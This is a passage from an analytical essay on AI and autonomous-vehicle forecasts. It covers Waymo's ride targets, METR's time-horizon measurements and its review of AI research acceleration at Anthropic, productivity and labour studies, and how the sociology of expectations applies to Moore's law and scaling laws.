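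These people disagree about whether the promise was useful, and all of them can be right. It was inaccurate, though, because Ford named the year and missed it. A company that names a near date because investors want one shouldn't later ask to be judged on a historian's longer timescale. Critics should be held to the same standard. Those who said in 2021 that the cars were late were right, but those who concluded that the cars would never come inferred too much from the missed date.

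Investors who waited did better than those who believed the early dates. Analysts valued Waymo at about $30 billion five years before its February 2026 funding round, which valued it at $126 billion (Fortune, 2026). That is growth of 33 per cent a year, although part of it is new money from investors. The valuation also still rests on expected profits. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

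Waymo's co-CEO, Tekedra Mawakana, said in late 2025 that the company would be giving a million rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. She was still defending the target in February, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). With a little over half that number reported and the freeways closed, Waymo will almost certainly miss it. But the target was based on actual growth. Weekly rides had doubled every seven months in the 21 months before February, from 50,000 to 400,000, and reaching a million by December required them to double about every eight. When Musk promised a million robotaxis in 2019, he was counting cars that Tesla had sold or was about to sell, none of which could yet drive themselves, and assuming that a software update would enable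 them to.

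## What AI does in real work in 2026

The work that language models do in offices is harder to count than Waymo's rides, which either reach their destination or don't. A model may write a program that a person then partly rewrites, or a report that nobody needed. Researchers have measured both what models can finish alone and what people achieve with them, and the results for 2026 differ greatly between the two.

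### How METR measures a time horizon

You can't compare 80 per cent on an easy benchmark with 80 per cent on a hard one, and AI systems soon reach the top of each. METR addresses this by rating every task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original study combined three sets of tasks. One contains 66 small steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and another contains research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

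METR then runs a model on all the tasks and fits a curve to the results. It is a logistic curve, according to Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, which means that the chance of success falls smoothly from nearly 1 on very short tasks to nearly 0 on very long ones. One way to write it is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon for 50 per cent success, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model itself may need only minutes.

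Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. Those two figures imply that k is about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length cut the odds of success by about a third. The same curve would give a 99 per cent horizon of about seven seconds. The curve shouldn't be trusted that far from the data, but it does suggest that a five-hour horizon is not a good reason to leave a model unsupervised for hours.

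The 50 per cent horizon has grown very fast. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts it at about 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

### Where the measure runs out

To find a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR could say only that the model's horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes. METR had already enlarged its task set that January, but it warned about noise again in May when it estimated Claude Mythos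 Preview's horizon at roughly 16 hours, as Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* notes.

In a METR update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that public models' ability to do AI research is growing quickly and has become harder to measure. The time horizon is therefore good evidence that the best models of 2026 have passed a day's work on tasks of this type, but poor evidence of how far past it they are.

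METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin lists several differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, none involves working with or against others, few require the model to manage a limited resource, and few can be ruined by a single mistake. Lee adds that people at work often have to find out what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

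Witkin also complains that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. If those people were slow, every horizon on the chart is too long. But if they were slow by about the same factor on all the tasks, that wouldn't change the doubling time, which is what has alarmed people.

Even forecasters who have relied on the chart have doubts about what it means. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that it was unclear what horizon a model would need before a leading AI company could do without its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up those programmers.

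### Naam's nine minutes

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the charts are badly misleading about real work. He argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that AI companies have now published better evidence, on how often AI succeeds at the tasks their own researchers give it. In September, OpenAI published monthly figures for January to July 2026, and in November it published a longer series with a revised method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period.

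By Naam's reading, AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He compares these task lengths, or horizons, with those predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had tested, the 80 per cent horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. The predicted horizons are roughly six hours at Google and nine hours at OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times the real ones. The horizon in the original AI 2027 scenario is more than 100 times too long.

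Naam deserves credit for adjusting the OpenAI figure in the direction that hurts his argument. OpenAI had reported a shorter horizon, and he raised it to 16 minutes to allow for vague or impossible requests from researchers and for faults in the AI's tools. His figure therefore depends partly on his judgement, although he finds that other reasonable adjustments leave his conclusions much the same.

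METR had expected part of the gap. A programmer who knows a piece of software well can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people whose times METR uses, so a job that METR rates at several hours may take OpenAI's own researcher well under an hour. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a factor of three or four, which untidy tasks could plausibly explain.

The 33-fold gap would matter little if it were about to close, and five doublings would close it in about 20 months if the horizon doubled every four months. Naam's more important claim is therefore that the real horizon is growing more slowly than that. He finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or METR's trend predicts.

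That claim rests on four months of data from one company, since Google has published data for only one period. Progress is also hard to measure with such data because researchers change what they ask models to do, whereas METR can give each new model the same tasks. If researchers give a better model vaguer problems of the same length that they used to keep for themselves, its success rate might hardly change even though it has improved a lot. The company data are good evidence of what researchers could rely on in 2026, but weaker evidence that capabilities were growing slowly.

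### METR inside Anthropic

Another way to judge whether AI is useful for AI research is to check whether the research has sped up. METR's staff examined this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, internal surveys and counts of code, and interviewed about 15 employees. They published their findings on 5 November.

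METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR judged overall that progress was "around twice" as fast, but it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and it limits the claim to well-specified tasks.

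METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, mainly by assisting researchers and only rarely by contributing on its own. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4 per cent.

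The evidence for the cause is weaker than the evidence for the acceleration. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain isn't the whole company's. It had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and coarse questions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to avoid relying on opinions by measuring code output instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024, and Kwa calculates that this implies researchers became more than twice as productive. He has to assume that a line of code is as valuable and as concise as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

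There are other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration:

- The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason before answering. No one credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit a year later.
- dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the points well.
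- Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

METR allows for some of this, since it thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. The late-benefit explanation also fits Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026), which found acceleration in three of four measures across the industry and attributed it to reasoning models. Later data should help separate the explanations, because Anthropic's new rate should level off if the gain was a one-off and keep rising if AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI.

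Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models.

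Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast. But METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in August and judged that it understated the acceleration.

### Research without a human

METR has also tested AI agents doing research without help, with much more modest results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers and estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

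Six AI models then started from the record of March 2026, with up to $10,000 each to spend on computing. At the volunteers' cost per unit of speed-up, $10,000 would yield a speed-up of about 4 per cent. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, achieved about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent, while two older models achieved no speed-up that survived checking. METR's estimates of the "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI gives better value than a person, ranged from $0 to $3,300.

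The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and the volunteers had already made the easy improvements. The contest's organiser thought about 70 per cent of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original. These results are compatible with METR's finding that the gains at Anthropic came mostly from people working with AI.

### Programmers with a stopwatch

People use AI most for programming, and several studies have measured how it affects the time programmers take. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether a developer could use AI on each task. Developers took 19 per cent longer on the tasks where they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

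The slowdown is out of date because the tools were from early 2025. The misjudgement still matters because most of the evidence about productivity in 2026, including Anthropic's polls, consists of people's opinions of their own speed. People were wrong by 39 percentage points about work they had just finished, so we have little reason to trust a figure of 12 times.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, but both results were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI presumably helped most with those tasks. Their reluctance to work without AI is weak evidence that the tools had become useful,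 although the developers in the first trial had liked AI too.

Larger field experiments found gains even with older tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, each of which gave a random selection of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant completed about 26 per cent more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. A task counted as complete when a developer submitted a set of changes to the code, so the result measures weekly output rather than the value of the software.

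The amount of code written can be a poor guide to its value. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with similar projects that hadn't. Adopters wrote much more code at first, but the increase faded, while the code stayed more complicated and produced more automatic warnings of possible faults. Alphabet reports that AI now generates half of Google's new code. That figure measures how much programmers use AI, and Google could reach it without releasing any more software than before.

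### Customers, profits and jobs

Customers' spending is harder to dismiss. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at 8 times a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at three to four times a year and Anthropic at ten times. Revenue was already well above what most forecasters had expected.

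These figures are unaudited. Some come from company announcements and others from leaks to journalists, and they are usually "annualised", meaning a recent month's sales are multiplied to get a yearly rate. A company that sells $1 billion of services in its best month can report an annualised $12 billion without ever selling that much in a year. Anthropic's sale of shares should help, because American law requires audited accounts for it.

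Todd thinks that prices are more likely to understate AI's value than to overstate it, because competition from free models keeps them down. This is persuasive for customers who have used a product for a year and renewed, but less so for a company that buys AI for all its staff because its competitors have, and finds out later whether it helps. During the revenue boom, most companies reported that AI had little effect on their results. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 39 per cent of respondents attributed any of their company's operating profit to AI, and most of those put the share below 5 per cent.

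Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent had seen no effect on either employment or productivity in the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. The answers are also self-reported, and executives may not notice a small gain spread across many departments, but they have no obvious reason to understate it.

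The best evidence on jobs comes from official and payroll records. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to government data. Chatbots made no detectable difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 1 or 2 per cent. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, which could hardly have changed their pay much, however good the chatbot was at the tasks they gave it.

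Averages may hide losses among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, employment had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The researchers controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, but other causes are hard to rule out because technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates rose in 2022. Both studies cover models from 2025 or before, so we can't use them to predict the effects of agents that work for hours.

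### How 16 minutes can double a researcher's speed

Naam's short horizons and METR's doubling at Anthropic could both be right, even though they look contradictory. For example, a researcher might have a task that she could do in 16 minutes and that a model completes four times out of five. If she needs 3 minutes to write the request and check the answer, and does the task herself whenever the model fails, it takes her 3 + 0.2 × 16 = 6.2 minutes on average, so she works 2.6 times as fast. If requesting and checking take 13 minutes, the average is 16.2 minutes, and she would be faster without AI.

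The same calculation works for longer tasks with lower success rates. If a model completes half of her four-hour tasks, and she needs 20 minutes to request and check each one, her average time per task falls from 240 minutes to 140.

Whether a capability becomes a useful product depends heavily on how easily someone can check the result. Programmers can run tests, which helps explain why they have adopted AI faster than most workers. In a job where checking means redoing the work, a model's time horizon could double several times without saving anyone time. Claims about what AI would be able to do have mostly come true early. The claim that it would make a good assistant for programmers looks sound as of late 2026, although nobody has properly measured how much time the newest tools save. The evidence does not yet support the claim that companies could leave AI to work alone, except on a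 few tasks.

Claims about AI's effects have the least support so far. The revenue shows that AI is already a large business, but most of the companies paying for it don't yet see a benefit in their accounts. Some may be wasting their money, while others may be like the factory owners who had bought electric motors but not yet rebuilt their factories. It isn't possible to distinguish between these cases from a survey of this year's profits.

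## Can the sociology of expectations explain promises that come true?

Many promises about what AI systems would be able to do have come true since 2012, some earlier than promised. This seems to be a problem for the sociology of expectations, because its best-known stories end in disappointment. Its scholars can answer that they study the effects of promises, and that a promise can attract money and staff whether or not it comes true.

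This is a good answer to the complaint that the field makes poor forecasts. But its scholars also hold that expectations help to shape technology. If that's right, they should be able to help explain why some promises come true and others don't.

### The same explanation for true and false beliefs

The field's defence rests on the symmetry principle, which the sociologist David Bloor set out in his 1976 book *Knowledge and Social Imagery*. Historians of science often explained belief in a false theory by its supporters' ambition, religion or politics, and belief in a true one by the evidence. Bloor wanted them to explain both by the same kinds of cause.

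Applied to AI, the principle guards against hindsight. In 2013 managers at a Houston hospital believed that Watson would help to treat cancer, and in 2020 people at OpenAI believed that larger language models would be far more useful. The later success of those models can't explain OpenAI's confidence, since nobody could know about it yet. Both groups had seen an impressive demonstration and wanted to be first. Brown and Michael notice that people who look back on a technology tend to explain its success or failure by its properties, and forget how many organisational and material accidents it once depended on.

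Symmetry is a rule for explaining beliefs, though, not for explaining why a machine works. A sociologist can explain IBM's confidence and OpenAI's in the same way and still not know why one product gave bad advice and the other became useful. Bloor never denied that the material world matters. Brown and Michael go a little further than his argument requires when they call the other factors "equally important". They may be for some technologies, but showing that takes evidence about each case.

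### Prophecies that fulfil themselves

In a 1948 essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton told a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, the bank can't turn its loans into cash fast enough, and it fails. For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy had to be false at the start, and this one was, because the bank would have survived if people hadn't believed the rumour.

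Merton treated self-fulfilling prophecies as pathological. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie prefers his colleague Barry Barnes's view that all social institutions work this way. Money, for instance, has value because people expect others to accept it.

MacKenzie later distinguished three strengths of performativity, which *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises. In the weakest, people use a model. In the second, using it changes what they do, and in the strongest, using it makes the world more like the model. The standard example of the strongest kind is a formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. Traders in Chicago took up the formula in the 1970s, and market prices then moved closer to it. Most studies of AI promises show only that the promises changed what people did, which is a weaker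 claim than saying that a promise made itself true.

Perdomo and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2020. A forecast is stable, in their sense, if it's still accurate after people have acted on it. Suppose an industry would improve its product by 10 per cent a year with no target at all, and that each percentage point of improvement everybody expects adds three-quarters of a point, because firms work harder to keep up. If the industry expects x per cent, it gets

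10 + 0.75x

If people expect a 40 per cent improvement, they get 40 per cent. The forecast is accurate, although three-quarters of the improvement happened only because people expected it. If they expect 100 per cent, they get 85. That forecast is too high, but it leads to a larger improvement than the accurate one. If forecasters then lower their figure to 85, they get about 74, and if they keep revising it to match each result, they end up near 40. The accuracy of a promise is therefore a poor guide to how much it affected the outcome, which is one reason for sociologists to study the two separately.

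### How the chip industry kept to Moore's law

Moore's law is the field's standard example of a forecast that an industry organised itself to meet. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component would keep doubling every year, reaching 65,000 in 1975. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, explains that Moore's reasoning was economic. Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one, until defects in the silicon spoil so many chips that the cost rises again. Moore had plotted the lowest-cost number of components for a few years and extended the line.

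Moore's forecast for 1975 was quite accurate. That year he changed the doubling time to about two years, and later writers often gave eighteen months. Mollick concludes that Moore's law stayed accurate partly because people kept replacing it with another law. Moore also left the chips of 1965 to 1968 off his graph because they fell short of what was possible. His business partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two popular articles in 1977 without that explanation, so readers saw nearly twenty years of smooth growth.

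MacKenzie argued that trends like this one last partly because engineers believe they will. His best evidence comes from supercomputers, which designers broadly expected to become ten times as fast every five years. The designer of the ETA 10 told MacKenzie that he first decided to make it ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told the designer to expect chips about four times as fast, so he used several processors at once to get the remaining factor of 2.5. Designers also avoided aiming above the expected rate, because a more ambitious machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail.

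Chip making needed a shared target even more. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains that it involves many interdependent steps, with different firms supplying the tools and materials for each. No firm can see everything the others are doing, so they all aim at the same published rate. Intel relied on these suppliers, and *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) describes how Moore and his associates promoted the law and set up industry roadmaps that fixed the direction and pace of work. By 1996 Moore himself was calling the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted in RethinkX's *Disruption and Moore's Law Part 1*).

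The roadmaps can't explain the first decade, however, because they didn't exist yet. Moore told Mollick that he doubted anybody was planning a business around the law in 1975. Lécuyer thinks Moore designed the law from the start to drive innovation and sell chips, so Moore may have been too modest about his early influence. Even so, one company's sales argument is much weaker than a plan a whole industry follows. Most likely, Moore first noticed a trend, and firms later organised themselves to keep it going.

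Belief alone couldn't keep Intel ahead. Its dominance lasted until the mid-2010s, when a new generation of its chips arrived years late, even though the company had every reason to want them on time. MacKenzie had allowed for this, writing that many widely held predictions about technology prove false and that it would be foolish to deny that materials play a part.

### Scaling laws

AI has its own candidate for a Moore's law. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured a model's loss, which is a score for how badly it predicts the next fragment of a text. If L is the loss and N is the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in the network), they found that

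L = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant of about 88 trillion, as long as the model has enough data and training. This is a power law: each tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84.

GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. For models of these sizes the formula gives

- GPT-2: (88,000 / 1.5)^0.076 ≈ 2.30
- GPT-3: (88,000 / 175)^0.076 ≈ 1.60

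A loss of 2.30 means the model typically gives the correct next fragment a probability of e^(−2.30), or about one in ten. At a loss of 1.60, the probability is about one in five. The improvement is predictable, but halving the loss takes a model roughly 9,000 times as large.

Part of this was wrong. Kaplan's team advised a laboratory with ten times the computing power to make its model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Their formula has separate terms for the number of parameters and the amount of text, D:

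L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text isn't fully predictable. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion fragments. In the formula, its limited size adds only 0.05 to the loss, while its limited training text adds 0.25. Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size trained on 1.4 trillion fragments, gets a lower loss from the formula (1.94 against 1.99) for about the same computing power. It also beat Gopher in tests. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) calls this measurement possibly the most influential of its kind.

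These formulas helped justify spending. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that many institutions began to build large models "in response to the predictability afforded by scaling laws", and because they could use the models in profitable products. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the scaling laws have held while models grew a millionfold, and investors have used them to guide major decisions. The report adds that the laws predict technical scores but may not predict value to users. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

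A scaling law is a different kind of forecast from Moore's law. Moore predicted how many components a chip would hold by a certain date, while Kaplan's team predicted how well a model of a certain size would perform, without saying whether anyone would build it. Belief in the formula could persuade people to build the model, but it couldn't change the exponent of 0.076 that relates the model's size to its loss.

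The error of 2020 is nearly a natural experiment on this point. For two years, several leading laboratories followed the advice and trained very large models on too little text. They had money and broadly agreed with each other, so if shared belief could make such a relationship true, it would have done so then. Their models remained worse than they needed to be.

### Trend, resources or luck

A promise about technology can come true for at least three reasons, and each should leave different evidence.

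| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Trend: it would have happened anyway | People who ignored the forecast got similar results, and the pace didn't change when the forecast became well known |
| Resources: the forecast attracted what made it true | Money and staff arrived because of the forecast, and the results depended on how much arrived |
| Luck: it was one hit among many misses | Most forecasts of the same kind failed, and the successful forecasters did no better than others the next time |

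Luck is easy to underrate because people forget the misses. If twenty promoters each make a promise with a 5 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. A promoter who succeeds will probably claim later that he knew he would. To rule out luck, you need a list of promises that someone compiled before the results came in.

Trends are harder to separate from resources, because a trend can look automatic for as long as somebody has a reason to pay for it. In The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly describes a curve of rising speeds that pointed to a satellite in 1957 and a Moon landing soon after. Even optimists such as the novelist Arthur C. Clarke didn't expect a landing before about 2000. Kelly asks whether the curve fulfilled itself or revealed something deep in the technology. Neither seems right, because few people were planning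 by the curve, and the landing took an enormous government programme that the United States paid for because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union. The landings stopped when the money did, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972.

### Neural networks before 2012

The resources explanation fits the 2012 ImageNet result poorly. Most vision researchers thought neural networks were a dead end, and those who worked on them had little money. One of their main supporters was the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which from 2004 funded a small programme led by Geoffrey Hinton. If high shared expectations had been necessary, the breakthrough should have come from a method most researchers believed in. Galanos found that other AI techniques also kept improving during the AI winters.

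Most of what the Toronto team needed had accumulated for other reasons. People had put millions of photographs on the internet, which made a large labelled collection possible, and graphics chips existed because gamers paid for them. This favours the trend explanation, because once the pictures and chips existed, somebody was likely to try a large network on them before long.

The sociology of expectations can still explain part of this case. The chips had become so fast partly because the industry had spent decades meeting its own forecasts. So expectations helped produce the result, but they were expectations about chips, held by people who weren't thinking about neural networks.

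Low expectations also have effects. Dandurand and colleagues note that strongly negative ones can kill a line of research. They didn't kill neural network research, but they may have delayed it by an unknown number of years, since students who heard that neural networks were hopeless had good reason to study something else.

Luck explains these three researchers' fame better than it explains the result. Many scientists spend their careers on an unfashionable method that never works, and few people write their history. But most entrants in the following year's contest used deep networks and did well with them, so the method's success was not luck.

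### Language models

For language models the resources explanation is much stronger. Expectations rose first among a few laboratories, and then money followed and paid for the computing that made the models better. Kaplan's team also found that the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is computing power. A laboratory with a thousandth of the computing power would therefore have a loss about 41 per cent higher (1,000^0.05 ≈ 1.41), which is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in the example above. If investors had stayed sceptical, the chatbots of 2023 would very likely have come years later.

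The money produced better models only because larger models trained on more text predict it better, a regularity that different companies have found in different countries and with different data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* is an attempt to derive this relationship from the structure of the data. Its theory implies that language models could still learn somewhat more efficiently from additional text than they do, a claim that a sociologist cannot check.

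Researchers have in effect repeated the promise with each larger model, and they have usually been right about the loss. That makes luck a less reasonable explanation than it would be if the promise had come true only once. Researchers have been right less often about what the models would be worth to customers.

### Failures with plenty of money

Several famous projects had promises and money but still failed. Japan's Fifth Generation project had a national promise and $500 million behind it. IBM spent about $4 billion on companies with health data. Ford and General Motors promised driverless cars to investors who were eager to believe them. In each case the promise–requirement cycle ran much as it did for language models, at least at first, so the cycle can't explain why language models succeeded and these projects failed.

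The difference between Watson and GPT-3 is partly technical. A language model learns by predicting text that already exists, so its predictions can be checked against the text itself. Cancer treatment has no comparable source of correct answers, and IBM couldn't have obtained one by buying more records.

Driverless cars are a more complicated case. Waymo, Cruise and Argo all benefited from the same wave of expectations, but only Waymo still runs a taxi service. Part of the reason is clearly that its owner, Alphabet, kept funding it. Expectations help explain that funding, since Alphabet must have gone on believing in the cars after other backers had stopped. But the funding would have achieved little if Waymo's cars hadn't kept improving.

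### When results beat expectations

The hardest cases for the theory are those where AI did better than almost anyone had expected. Professional forecasters thought the best system would score 12.7 per cent on the MATH benchmark in June 2022. It scored 50.3 per cent, so their shared expectation can't have been self-fulfilling.

Expectations may still have helped. In the invented industry above, an expectation of 20 per cent produces 10 + 15 = 25, so the result beats the forecast even though the forecast contributed 15 of the 25 points. Similarly, general excitement about AI could have attracted the money for the computers behind a result that nobody foresaw. The overshoot does rule out the mechanism that MacKenzie found in supercomputers, where designers aimed at the expected figure and moderated their ambitions to match it. Something other than a shared target must have determined how far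 the score rose.

Defenders of the theory can reply that the expectations that mattered were private. Dandurand and colleagues, drawing on work by the sociologist Kornelia Konrad, distinguish collective expectations, which people attribute to everyone else, from those of particular people or groups. A humanitarian worker may know that her colleagues expect a lot from machine learning and privately think it's a waste of money. It is just as possible for a few believers to press on while everyone around them expects little.

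There is good evidence that such believers existed, including the ImageNet winners and Shane Legg, who made his AGI forecast in 2011. Without people like them, the work would probably have started later.

The reply preserves the idea that expectations matter, but it loses what made the theory interesting, which was its account of how a promise coordinates strangers. Ministries fund the promised technology, suppliers plan around it and rivals fear missing out. A belief shared by five people in a university laboratory has none of these effects. It gives them a reason to work, as shared beliefs do in nearly every project.

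It also makes the theory very hard to refute, because for almost any success you can find someone who expected it. A fair test would include the small groups that were just as confident and failed. In 1984 the American researcher Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand as a large collection of logical rules. He worked on it for nearly forty years, until his death in 2023, but programs that learned from text became useful for everyday questions before Cyc did. His conviction was at least as strong as the Toronto team's, so to explain why they succeeded and he mostly didn't, one has to compare their methods.

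Finally, the models often surprised even their developers. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* mainly argues that developers can predict a larger model's loss but often can't predict which tasks it will learn to do. A company's private expectations may explain why it built a model, but they can't explain an ability it discovered only afterwards.

### Which cases scholars choose

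The theory may have trouble explaining promises that come true partly because of the examples its scholars know best. They have written a great deal about gene therapy, stem cells, nanotechnology and animal organs for transplant. Nik Brown describes the life sciences as a rapid alternation of hype and disappointment, but concedes that "this might be an exaggerated picture".

Choosing cases this way can badly distort a general conclusion. Suppose 60 out of 100 big technological promises fail, and a failure is three times as likely as a success to be studied, because it leaves behind angry investors and a public inquiry. Failures will then make up 82 per cent of the published cases (180 / 220). Someone who read all the studies would be too pessimistic, even if every study were excellent.

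The charge is only partly fair. Brown and Michael chose fields that had few products yet, and a scholar can't know at that stage how a case will end. One of the field's favourite examples, Moore's law, is also a success. The bias is more likely to arise later, when people decide which studies to cite.

A partial remedy is to study modest promises as well. John Gardner, Gabrielle Samuel and Clare Williams did this in *Sociology of Low Expectations* (2015), a study of a hospital team that implanted electrodes in children's brains to treat movement disorders. Families arrived with high hopes, often from the media. The doctors replaced these with cautious, personal goals, such as making it easier to dress a child. This helped the treatment continue, because everyone had agreed beforehand what would count as success. So a project can gain support without hype, contrary to what some accounts of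 the promise–requirement cycle suggest.

That still leaves out cases like ImageNet. The doctors deliberately lowered expectations to a level they thought they could meet, whereas the vision researchers of 2011 mistakenly had low expectations. Understanding AI after 2012 requires studies of people who sincerely expected too little, and of how their doubts affected hiring, grants and the choice of research topics.

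### What the theory has to borrow

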